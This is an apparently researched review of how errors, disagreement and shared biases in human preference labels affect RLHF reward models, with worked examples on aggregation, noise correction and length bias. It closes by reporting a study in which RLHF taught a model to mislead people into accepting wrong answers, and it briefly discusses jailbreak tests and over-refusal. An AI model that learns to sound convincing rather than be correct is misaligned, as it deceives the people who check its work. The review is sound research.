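Wu takes the 91% of swaps that went unchallenged as evidence that raters' preferences depend partly on how the question is asked. But 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because in ordinary labelling the system records the choice when the person clicks, and nobody swaps it afterwards. Someone may choose carefully and then forget which of two short, unfamiliar texts they chose, especially when the texts have no labels and only one is still on the screen, yet still be able to make the same choice again.

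The 9% also seems to understate how much some people remembered. A swap counted as noticed only if the person explicitly wrote that the answer shown was not the one they had chosen. In 69 of the 200 cases (34.5%), the explanation matched the content of the original choice rather than the answer on the screen. Nine people who had not objected to any swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have suspected an error at the time but thought it wasn't their place to complain.

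Some swaps may have been hard to notice because the two answers were very similar. Wu excluded only pairs that differed in 10% or less of their text. Missing a swap is less worrying if the person barely preferred one answer than if the answers were very different and the person strongly preferred one. Wu doesn't report how strong these participants' preferences were, so we can't tell the two cases apart.

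Wu did not test whether the first choices were reliable, which would have meant showing people the same pairs again and letting them choose afresh. The paper lists this as future work. Earlier choice-blindness studies that Wu cites give some reason to expect that choices would change. People who had accepted a swapped face as their own choice tended to prefer that face in later choices, and people who had accepted reversed answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. These results suggest that a false report of someone's choice can change what they prefer, but not that their original preference was random.

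The experiment is stronger evidence against relying on raters' explanations. In 42 cases (21%), people described merits that belonged to the answer they had rejected, and in another 71 they wrote something too vague to match either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". When people didn't notice a swap, their explanations were about as long as their genuine ones and took about as long to write. A developer who asks raters to justify their choices may therefore get fluent, specific reasons unrelated to the choice.

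## When raters disagree, is someone wrong?

Two raters may disagree even if each would make the same choice again next week. One view is that at most one of them is right, and that we should find out which. The Dawid–Skene model assumes this, as does a developer who keeps the majority's choice and discards the rest. The other view is that a split vote contains information about the item or the raters, and that keeping only the majority label loses it.

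The evidence for the first view is strongest when someone can check the answer. In Snow and colleagues' word-sense task, for example, the crowd's combined answers proved correct. Some disagreement must also come from raters who contradict themselves.

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued for the second view using medical texts. They asked crowdworkers which relation a sentence expressed between two terms. Everyone chose "treats" for a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Workers disagreed about a sentence that said DDT was used to control the insects that spread typhus during the Second World War, when antibiotics were scarce. A reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't state it. Their disagreement shows that the sentence is a poor example for teaching software to recognise statements about treatment.

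Experts couldn't settle such cases, because they agreed with one another on only 30% of the sentences. Where they agreed, the crowd's most popular answer matched theirs 95% of the time.

Aroyo and Welty conclude that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", which goes further than their evidence. They criticise experts for marking haemophilia as the cause of a joint disease in a sentence that mentions only a relationship between the two. The experts knew that haemophilia causes the disease and read this into the text. That criticism makes sense only if some readings are wrong. Aroyo and Welty also label workers as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker. This rule catches people who click at random, but it would also catch a lone specialist.

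Disagreement can also come from an ambiguous question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could make the same choices every time, so checking their consistency wouldn't reveal the difference. More detailed instructions might, but Aroyo and Welty warn that these can produce agreement without improving the labels. For example, one set of guidelines told raters to treat geographic relations as permanent, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from Washington counted as evidence that she was there.

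Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on labelling from 2020 to 2025 and argue that the field still treats disagreement as technical noise.

### Why raters split over chatbot answers

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They called a pair of answers "diverging" if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

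The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes, allowing several causes for each pair. The table gives the shares for five of the causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
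| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One user, for example, asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. In one answer the chatbot introduced itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than raters' mistakes. However, they inferred the causes from the texts, so their evidence shows that a reasonable person could have preferred either answer, but not that taste is why the raters disagreed. When two answers differ in length, for example, raters could disagree because they prefer different lengths or because one of them was careless.

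The number of split votes doesn't show whether raters have different preferences either. If four raters all preferred the same option in each pair but picked it only 80% of the time, roughly the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 59% of pairs would still get a split vote. A better test would be to show the same raters the same pairs again. If they made the same choices, carelessness couldn't explain the splits.

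Standard reward models don't detect disagreement between raters, whatever its cause. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between a model's scores for two answers was a sign that raters had strongly disagreed. They measured how often the gap was smaller for a contested pair than for an agreed one. Guessing would give 50%. Bradley–Terry reward models scored between 44% and 49%, even when they were trained on every vote instead of the majority's choice. A language model trained with these scores would therefore be pushed towards one answer in a contested pair about as strongly as towards an answer that everyone prefers.

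### Differences between people and countries

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 can show that raters disagree, but not whether people from different backgrounds disagree in predictable ways. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) can show both. It covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to represent the UK and the US. Each person had about five conversations with chatbots. Up to four of the 21 models answered the opening message, and the person rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

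Participants largely agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They were much more divided about whether it should reflect their own values, where scores averaged 54 and varied widely. This fits the difference between questions of fact and questions of value, although people who all want a factual chatbot may still disagree about which answer is factual.

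The models' rankings depended on who was rating. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of this is probably chance. Kirk and colleagues found that a sample of 100 people gave very noisy rankings of the top ten models, and most of their regional groups covered only a few countries. Rankings also varied by topic. One model did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in ordinary ones, and another did the opposite.

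The researchers also simulated choosing a model on behalf of other people. They drew a panel from the US sample, picked the model that the panel rated highest, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Panels of 100 men chose models that suited the US sample less well than those chosen by panels of 100 people drawn from the whole sample. Models chosen by panels of 100 white participants appeared to suit the whole sample slightly better on average than those chosen by mixed panels, but to suit participants who weren't white less well.

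Participants in the US sample chose even the most popular model only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others, compared with 25% expected by chance. This figure is a share of choices rather than people, so it doesn't show that 55% of Americans would prefer a different model. The same person might prefer one model for recipes and another for politics. Kirk and colleagues also asked participants to spend two-thirds of their conversations on personal values or controversial subjects, so the data probably overstate how much people disagree in everyday use.

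### More than one acceptable answer

A rater who prefers one answer may still think the other is fine, but a forced choice can't record that. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in Malaysia in *Hidden Consensus*. A chatbot asked when the country became independent could say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

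Twenty Malaysians judged chatbot answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people saw each prompt with three answers and marked each answer as acceptable or not. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three raters. Chua and colleagues call the extra answers a hidden consensus, and a system that keeps only one winner would discard them.

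The 79% is weak evidence of this, because random ticking would produce about the same figure. Participants marked 65% of the answers (625 of 963) as acceptable. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers. Two or more answers won unanimous approval on 21.5% of prompts, which is also close to the 18% expected from random ticking. The participants gave written reasons, some of them thoughtful, so they probably weren't ticking at random. But the 79% could reflect a general willingness to approve rather than shared approval of particular answers.

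The study also claims that picking a single winner changes which answers look most popular. Answers in position A won 57 prompts and those in position B won 36, although B had slightly more approvals in total. But 44 of the 107 prompts had no unique winner, so these counts depend heavily on how the researchers broke ties.

A reward model scores every answer, so it doesn't have to discard the one that fewer raters preferred. Two acceptable answers can have nearly equal scores. The lower-scoring one is lost later, if training pushes the language model towards whichever answer scores slightly higher.

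### What a single scale does to a divided group

Suppose raters compare three answers to one prompt, and none of them makes a mistake. Sixty per cent rank the answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins both of its head-to-head votes, 60 to 40, but B has the highest average share of the vote. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, while A averages 60% and C averages 20%.

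A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison has to match each answer's total wins, so it puts B first:

| Comparison | Raters' choices | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 42% |
| A beats C | 60% | 78% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

Without C, A would rank first. Including C puts B ahead of A, even though every rater thinks C is worse than B. The ranking also depends on how often raters compare each pair. If they compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs, A returns to first place, even though no rater's preferences have changed.

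Whether B deserves to win depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose the majority value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the minority value B at 1 and A at 0. B then has the higher average, 0.94 to 0.60. But if the majority value B at only 0.1 and the minority value A at 0.9, A has the higher average, 0.96 to 0.46. The rankings are the same in both cases, so someone who sees only the rankings can't tell which case applies.

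### What comparisons can and can't reveal

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this example follows a general rule. They call anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't see, such as who the rater is, hidden context. Their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give each answer any score. Under those conditions, Bradley–Terry scores rank the answers by average win rate, which is equivalent to using a voting rule called the Borda count.

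They illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less often. This slightly improves the service for most users but badly harms the few who need the grants.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order matches the order by average benefit when hidden context adds independent random variation to each answer's value, with the same distribution for every answer (apart from some unusual distributions). Ordinary noise often fits that description, but a grant that matters enormously to one group does not. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

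The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. In the example with three answers, if the 60% who prefer A claimed to rank B last, B's average win rate would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would win.

Researchers in voting theory often judge a rule by whether it meets basic requirements, called axioms. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) considers two. The first, Pareto optimality, requires the final ranking to place one answer above another if every rater prefers it. The second, pairwise majority consistency, requires the rule to produce the majority's ranking whenever the majority's choices on all the pairs fit together into one. In the example, the majority's choices give A, B, C, so the Bradley–Terry order of B, A, C violates pairwise majority consistency.

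Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training and many other methods that minimise a convex loss can fail both requirements when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's known features and each rater's preferences also follow such a sum. This can happen even if every rater supplies a complete ranking.

A reward trained on raters' comparisons can contradict a preference that all the raters share. Ge and colleagues' construction shows how, illustrated here with length and politeness as the two features. The larger group of raters values greater length and greater politeness equally, while the smaller group only wants shorter answers. Most comparisons involve three answers with lengths of 2, 1 and 0 and politeness of 1, 1 and 0. The two groups rank these in opposite orders, and the scores that best fit their comparisons are evenly spaced. Length alone produces that spacing, so politeness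 gets a weight of zero. Suppose one answer is very slightly shorter than another, and is more polite by twice the difference in length. Both groups prefer it, but it gets a lower reward because it is shorter.

In November 2026, Hollender and Kraiczy showed in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimous preferences can still lose with more flexible models, where the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with limits on the size of its weights. For weighted sums, they recovered Pareto optimality in an idealised setting where the comparisons cover every direction of difference between answers evenly and all the differences are the same size, though majority consistency could still fail.

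These theorems show that failures are possible, not that they are common. Unanimity is also rare when there are many raters. Hollender and Kraiczy think the requirement matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, than when they are a crowd of raters.

### How much can a group lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured the possible damage in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define a method's distortion as the highest average benefit it could have achieved divided by the average benefit it did achieve, in the worst case. They assume that each person values each answer between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model, where $\beta$ sets how reliably people choose the answer they value more. At $\beta = 5$, someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99% of the time.

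If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

even with unlimited people. At $\beta = 5$ this is about 2.5, so the group may get only 40% of the benefit it could have had. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues imagine a small minority who love one answer and a majority who slightly prefer all the others. They set the size of the minority so that every comparison comes out even. The data then look like coin tosses, and nothing in them points to the answer with the highest average value.

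If RLHF puts no limit on how far the language model can move from its starting point, the distortion is guaranteed to be at most the square of that figure, or about 6.4 at $\beta = 5$. With the usual limit, the worst case can grow exponentially with $\beta$. This happens when raters mostly judged answers that the starting model almost never gives, because the scores then fit those comparisons well and fit the ones that affect the model's choices less well.

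An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the best possible figure with or without the limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in a vote, rather than giving each answer a score. In the example with three answers and no limit, it would always give A. If majority preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle, it would give each answer a third of the time.

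Nash learning has the better guarantee, but it doesn't always do better. If the majority barely prefer A and the minority strongly dislike it, RLHF's choice of B is better. Gölz and colleagues' guarantee also depends on people choosing less consistently when they care less, because that inconsistency is the only sign of how strongly they feel. As $\beta$ grows and choices become perfectly consistent, the guarantee disappears.

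### Remedies and how well they have worked

One remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict an average score and a spread, using Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. Some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the training data didn't show the models which standard a rater had used. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

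An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. The two models that predicted a range did worse at first, at 31% and 32%. Penalising contested answers, those with a wide predicted range, cut these rates to 20% and 13%, with little or no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. This is good evidence that a reward model can detect a clash between two instructions, but people's tastes may be harder to detect.

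Zhang and colleagues' version, trained on individual votes, supports that caution. It picked out contested pairs 62% of the time in MultiPref and 58% in HelpSteer2, and a related model reached 65% in HelpSteer2. The ordinary models did only about as well as chance, but these results are still unreliable for any single pair. A wide spread also doesn't show who disagrees or why.

Another approach uses what a developer knows about each user. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups that can overlap, such as age groups and language communities. The method learns one system that can give members of different groups different answers. With enough data, it meets the best possible distortion guarantee for every listed group at once. The developer has to list the groups in advance, and the method needs more data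 in total when some groups are small.

They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning, so it lost about 7% of the benefit its own best fixed choice would have given it, instead of 22%. The method worked as intended here, but a chatbot has far more than four possible answers, so the test doesn't show that the method would work at scale.

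Full personalisation would treat each person as a group of one. It needs much more data about each user and assumes that the user has stable preferences to learn. Kirk and colleagues also object that people may want things that are bad for them, such as a chatbot that acts like a human companion.

A developer could also choose a voting rule openly. Ge and colleagues designed one that fills the top place with the answer that wins the most head-to-head votes, then fills the remaining places in the same way. It considers only rankings that a weighted sum of features can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. The rule meets both of their requirements, but they didn't test it on a language model. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes another method for weighted sums. On both artificial and real data, this method broke the two requirements less often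 than Bradley–Terry training did.

### The chatbot still has to answer

A chatbot has to say something, so recording disagreement isn't enough, and the majority's choice is at least a defensible way to pick an answer. The case for following the majority is weaker where a single answer can serve both sides. A chatbot can explain what happened in Malaysia in both 1957 and 1963. If a request is ambiguous, it can ask what the user meant, and users can ask for shorter answers.

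Tests may discourage chatbots from asking for clarification. In WildBench, a benchmark where a language model grades chatbots, Zhang and colleagues found six divisive prompts on which one chatbot had done so, and it lost on five of them.

Refusals are harder, because a chatbot can't both give dangerous instructions and withhold them. Matching the refusal rate to the split among raters would be a poor compromise. If 60% of raters want a refusal and the chatbot refuses 60% of the time, a user who asks five times has a 92% chance of getting the instructions.

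Some developers might prefer to refuse a request whenever any rater objects. That protects a minority who see a danger that others miss, but it also lets a single careless click block a request. If each rater mistakenly objects to 5% of harmless requests, a panel of 20 would block 64% of them. A developer who sets the threshold in between needs to know how many objections are mistakes and decide how much weight the sincere ones deserve.

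## Which labelling errors do trained models pick up?

If a tenth of the labels in a preference dataset are wrong, the harm to a model trained on them can be slight or serious, depending on whether the errors follow a pattern. Random errors mostly cancel out over many examples. Errors that come from raters favouring longer answers all push in the same direction, so the model learns to write longer answers. Errors on close calls can have either effect, depending on whether raters are guessing or consistently favouring one kind of answer.

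### Random flips shrink the gaps but keep the order

Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, but record the wrong choice at random a fifth of the time. A wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded comparisons. The Bradley–Terry gap between the two scores falls from ln 9 = 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, slightly less than half its true size, but A still scores higher.

In general, a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ turns a true win rate $p$ into

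$$\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p$$

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below 50%, a higher true win rate produces a higher recorded one. If raters compare every pair equally often, the flips change each answer's average win rate by the same formula, so the ranking stays the same.

Randomly flipped choices shrink large score gaps the most. Suppose a good answer beats a clumsy one 95% of the time and a dangerous one 99.9% of the time. The true gaps, in log-odds, are 2.9 and 6.9. With 20% of choices flipped, they become 1.2 and 1.4, so the dangerous answer scores only slightly worse than the clumsy one.

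Flips also make data less informative. At a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, finding out which of two close answers people prefer takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons as it would without flips, which is 2.8 times as many at 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If the flip rate is known, a developer can undo the shrinkage. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived a corrected loss for this purpose. Let $\ell_A$ be the ordinary DPO loss when the label says A is better, and $\ell_B$ the loss when it says B is better. The corrected losses $c_A$ and $c_B$ should equal the ordinary ones on average, once random flips have had their effect:

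$$(1-\varepsilon)\,c_A + \varepsilon\,c_B = \ell_A$$

$$\varepsilon\,c_A + (1-\varepsilon)\,c_B = \ell_B$$

Multiplying the first equation by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, then subtracting, gives

$$c_A = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_A - \varepsilon\,\ell_B}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the model scores A 2 points above B and the flip rate is 20%. The ordinary loss is 0.13 if the label favours A and 2.13 if it favours B. The corrected losses are −0.54 and 2.79. If A is better, the label favours A 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss with clean labels.

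The price is a noisier training signal. The two ordinary losses always differ by the score gap $h$, so the corrected losses differ by $h/(1-2\varepsilon)$, and the variance caused by flips is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,h^2$$

This is 0.44$h^2$ at a flip rate of 20%, 6$h^2$ at 40% and 625$h^2$ at 49%. At 50% the formula divides by zero, because the labels contain no information. Chowdhury and colleagues note that dropping the division by $1-2\varepsilon$ leaves the best-fitting model unchanged and keeps the variance bounded. But that also shrinks the signal, so the signal-to-noise ratio is no better.

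An older method, conservative DPO, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it, which stops training from pushing any preference beyond $1-\varepsilon$. With 20% of labels flipped and a true win rate of 90%, ordinary DPO would learn a win rate of 74%, conservative DPO 64% and the corrected loss 90%. All three still rank A first, so the correction matters most when a developer needs to know how much better one answer is.

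The assumed flip rate also needs to be accurate. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by testing several values on held-out data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a range of 5% to 20% for most real annotation noise, but the agreement rate in Anthropic's data is consistent with nearly a quarter of its labels being wrong. An estimate that is too high can produce impossible win rates. If A wins 95% of recorded comparisons and the developer assumes a flip rate of 20%, the implied true win rate is (0.95 − 0.20)/0.60 = 125%.

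### What happened when Wu swapped the labels

Wu tested how much random labelling error a reward model can tolerate, using Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs, then trained reward models with either 86 million or 2 billion parameters on the results. Wu tested all the models on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

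Wu measured signal strength as the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers. The gap halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. The larger model's figure is approximate because it comes from a curve fitted to tests at 30% and 50%, with none in between. The formula for random flips predicts halving at similar flip rates, 19% for a pair with a true win rate of 90% and about 25% for a nearly even pair.

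Swapping a small share of the labels hardly changed accuracy. For the smaller model, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It dropped to chance, a fall of 17.4 points, only when 50% were swapped. Wu concludes that the usual check on a reward model would miss substantial damage to its training data.

That warning about accuracy scores is fair, particularly since the test labels contain mistakes too. If a quarter of them are wrong at random, a true drop of 1.8 points is measured as only 0.9. But a smaller gap between answers' scores isn't harmful in itself. Halving every score doesn't change which answer ranks highest, and a developer using RLHF can compensate by halving the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

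Changes in order are more worrying. With 10% of labels swapped, the reward model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels, and with 30% swapped, it ranked 20% differently. Some of these differences would probably appear even between two models trained on the same labels from different random starting points.

Wu also tested how well reward models trained on swapped labels select answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and the reward model trained on unswapped labels scored that selection. When the model trained on unswapped labels also made the selection, choosing the best of many answers raised the score by 0.335. The gain shrank as more labels were swapped and disappeared at 50%. Yet even the scores that the model trained on half-swapped labels gave its own selections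 rose with the number of candidates, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of four. A developer watching only those scores would see steady improvement.

No humans judged the selected answers, so the test measures agreement with a reward model trained on the original data, including any biases in that data.

Other studies disagree about how much random noise matters. Wu cites a 2024 paper by Shen, Sharma and Qin in which reward models seemed robust until 30% to 40% of labels were flipped. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites another 2024 paper, by Gao, Alon and Metzler, which found that 10% more flips could reduce a language model's win rate by 30%. The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. A reward model can still rank most pairs correctly when the language model trained on the same data gets noticeably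 worse.

### Replacing a label is different from flipping it

In March 2026, Afsharrad and colleagues reported that their reward model was robust to noisy labels. They trained it on seven levels of preference, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84.3% with the original labels to 80.4% with 25% of them corrupted and 75.7% with 50% corrupted. This looks much better than Wu's result, where 50% corruption left nothing to learn.

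Wu reversed labels, while Afsharrad and colleagues replaced them with random ones, so the two kinds of corruption aren't equivalent. On a seven-point scale, a random label has a 3 in 7 chance of favouring the wrong answer, a 3 in 7 chance of favouring the right answer and a 1 in 7 chance of being a tie. Replacing half the labels therefore reverses only about 21% of clear preferences. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced every label, accuracy fell to 53.2%, which is close to chance. Accuracy was also close to chance when Wu reversed half the labels.

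In another test, labels were moved up or down one level at random. Even with every label moved, accuracy was 84.6%. But this noise can never reverse a preference, because moving "slightly better" down one level makes it a tie. Upward and downward moves were also equally likely, so the test didn't simulate a rater who is always too generous. The result shows that the model tolerates errors in how strong a preference is, but not that it tolerates preferences for the wrong answer.

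### Errors on close calls

Real labelling mistakes are more common when two answers are similar, because they are harder to tell apart than a good answer and a terrible one. To test how the location of mistakes affects a model, Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, and separately on the 30% with the largest. Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal in models of both sizes, while swapping the clear ones left it largely intact. The smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the original after the close-pair swap, compared with 23% after the clear-pair swap.

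The result is surprising because reversing a pair that people split 55 to 45 should mislead a model less than reversing one they split 95 to 5. Wu doesn't explain why the opposite happened, so the experiment is worth repeating with other data. The experiment also doesn't represent ordinary guessing. Someone who can't tell two answers apart will pick the better one about half the time, but Wu reversed every close pair, as if raters reliably chose the worse answer whenever the decision was difficult.

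Guessing on close calls seems to do much less harm. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a large reward model in place of human raters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers. In one version, the reward model always chose the answer it scored higher. In another, its choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, so it often picked the lower-scoring answer when the scores were close. The second method changed 33.6% of the labels.

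The researchers trained smaller reward models on increasing amounts of this data and used each to select the best of up to 8,192 answers. With or without the noise, the quality of the selected answers rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under that rule, each tenfold increase in data helps slightly less than the one before, and noise equivalent to losing two-thirds of the comparisons should lower quality only modestly. The exact formula is less certain than the general shape of the curve, because a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels.

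This kind of noise doesn't need correcting, because the Bradley–Terry model already allows for it. A loss that treats every minority choice as a flipped label would exaggerate the gaps between scores.

### Estimating which labels are wrong

A more flexible correction gives each pair its own flip rate. Xu and colleagues estimate it from the length of the answers, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the gap between the model's implicit scores for the two answers. Their loss uses the same formula as Crowd-BT, the ranking method that estimates each rater's reliability, but estimates a reliability for each pair instead. If a pair's estimated flip rate exceeds 50%, training pushes the model towards the answer that was labelled as worse.

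To test the method, researchers reversed the labels on pairs with particular features, such as certain lengths, and trained a 1-billion-parameter language model. The table shows how often the model's implicit scores correctly ordered unaltered test pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-written ratings.

| Training method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
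| Conservative DPO | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
| Corrected DPO, one flip rate | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| Flip rate for each pair | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

Corrections that assume a single flip rate helped a little when 20% of labels were flipped and hardly at all at 40%, where Chowdhury and colleagues' loss did worse than guessing. The method with separate flip rates lost almost no accuracy. With an 8-billion-parameter model and 40% of labels flipped, it scored 78.9%, while the other methods scored between 57% and 67%.

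The test was well suited to the new method, because Xu and colleagues used length to help decide which labels to flip, and their model used length to find them. With real data, nobody knows which features go with mistakes. If raters really do prefer the shorter answer when both answers are long, a method like this may treat that preference as flipped labels on long pairs and change labels that were correct.

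The new method's better accuracy also didn't always produce much better answers. With 40% of labels flipped, the scores of the 1-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary DPO ranked test pairs barely better than chance, but the model still beat its starting version in 64.4% of comparisons judged by another language model. The new method's win rate was 69.8%.

### How noisy are real datasets?

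*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's confident predictions.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
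| Anthropic helpful-and-harmless | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The tenfold gap between the error rates for Anthropic's data and HelpSteer's may partly reflect the kind of labels collected, not just how careful the raters were. The three datasets with low rates contain ratings of individual answers, while Anthropic's records only which of two answers a rater chose. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in Anthropic's data, exactly twice the number of training pairs Wu used, so they seem to have treated each chosen answer as good and each rejected one as bad. A chosen answer can still be poor, so a program that checks one answer at a time would flag many correct labels as errors. Wu's estimate for this dataset and the one based on agreement rates are both much lower.

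A low error figure can also mislead, because a program that looks for inconsistent labels won't find consistent mistakes. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went unnoticed until someone inspected the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

Pan and colleagues propose leaving suspicious labels out of training. Their method matches each label with the model's scores for similar texts and discards the labels that fit worst, up to the share Cleanlab flagged. With simulated noise, the average squared error of an ordinary reward model's predictions was 0.083 on HelpSteer and 0.089 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The new method reduced these errors to 0.063 and 0.057, but the best earlier method had already achieved most of that reduction, with 0.066 and 0.062. Language models trained with the new reward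 model also resisted jailbreaks better, gaining 1 to 5 percentage points on three tests.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on correct labels being more consistent with one another than wrong ones. When raters share a bias, their biased labels are also consistent with one another, and the method may discard a careful rater who doesn't share the bias.

### Biases that raters share

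If two answers are equally good but raters pick the longer one 60% of the time, a majority of 25 raters will pick it about 85% of the time, so adding raters makes the mistake more likely. A reward model trained on enough of these choices will score the longer answer 0.41 points higher, and more data will only make that figure more precise. Correcting for random flips increases the bias. If the developer assumes a flip rate of 20%, the corrected loss treats the 60% as a true preference of 67%.

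Training or selection can then turn a mild bias into a large change in behaviour. Suppose answers vary independently in quality and length, and the reward model gives length 40% as much weight as quality. The highest-scoring of 64 answers will be much better than average, but also nearly 0.9 standard deviations longer.

Length is the easiest of these biases to measure. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that reinforcement learning with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary RLHF. Some of the preference for length is reasonable, because a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. But rewarding length alone rewards padding as much as useful detail.

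Wu's experiment suggests that random noise can make this problem worse. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. Longer answers still tended to score higher when half the labels were swapped, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Swapping half the labels removes almost all their information about length, so this tendency probably came from the model or the training process. Such tendencies may influence a reward model's scores more when the labels contain little information about quality.

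Formatting can have a similar effect. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that a reward model learned a strong preference for features such as bold text and lists when less than 1% of its training data favoured them. Random errors at that rate would be almost undetectable.

Raters can miss factual errors when an answer sounds assertive, as Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo reported in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues studied the effects of training that rewards answers for convincing people. They gave people limited time to check a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming.

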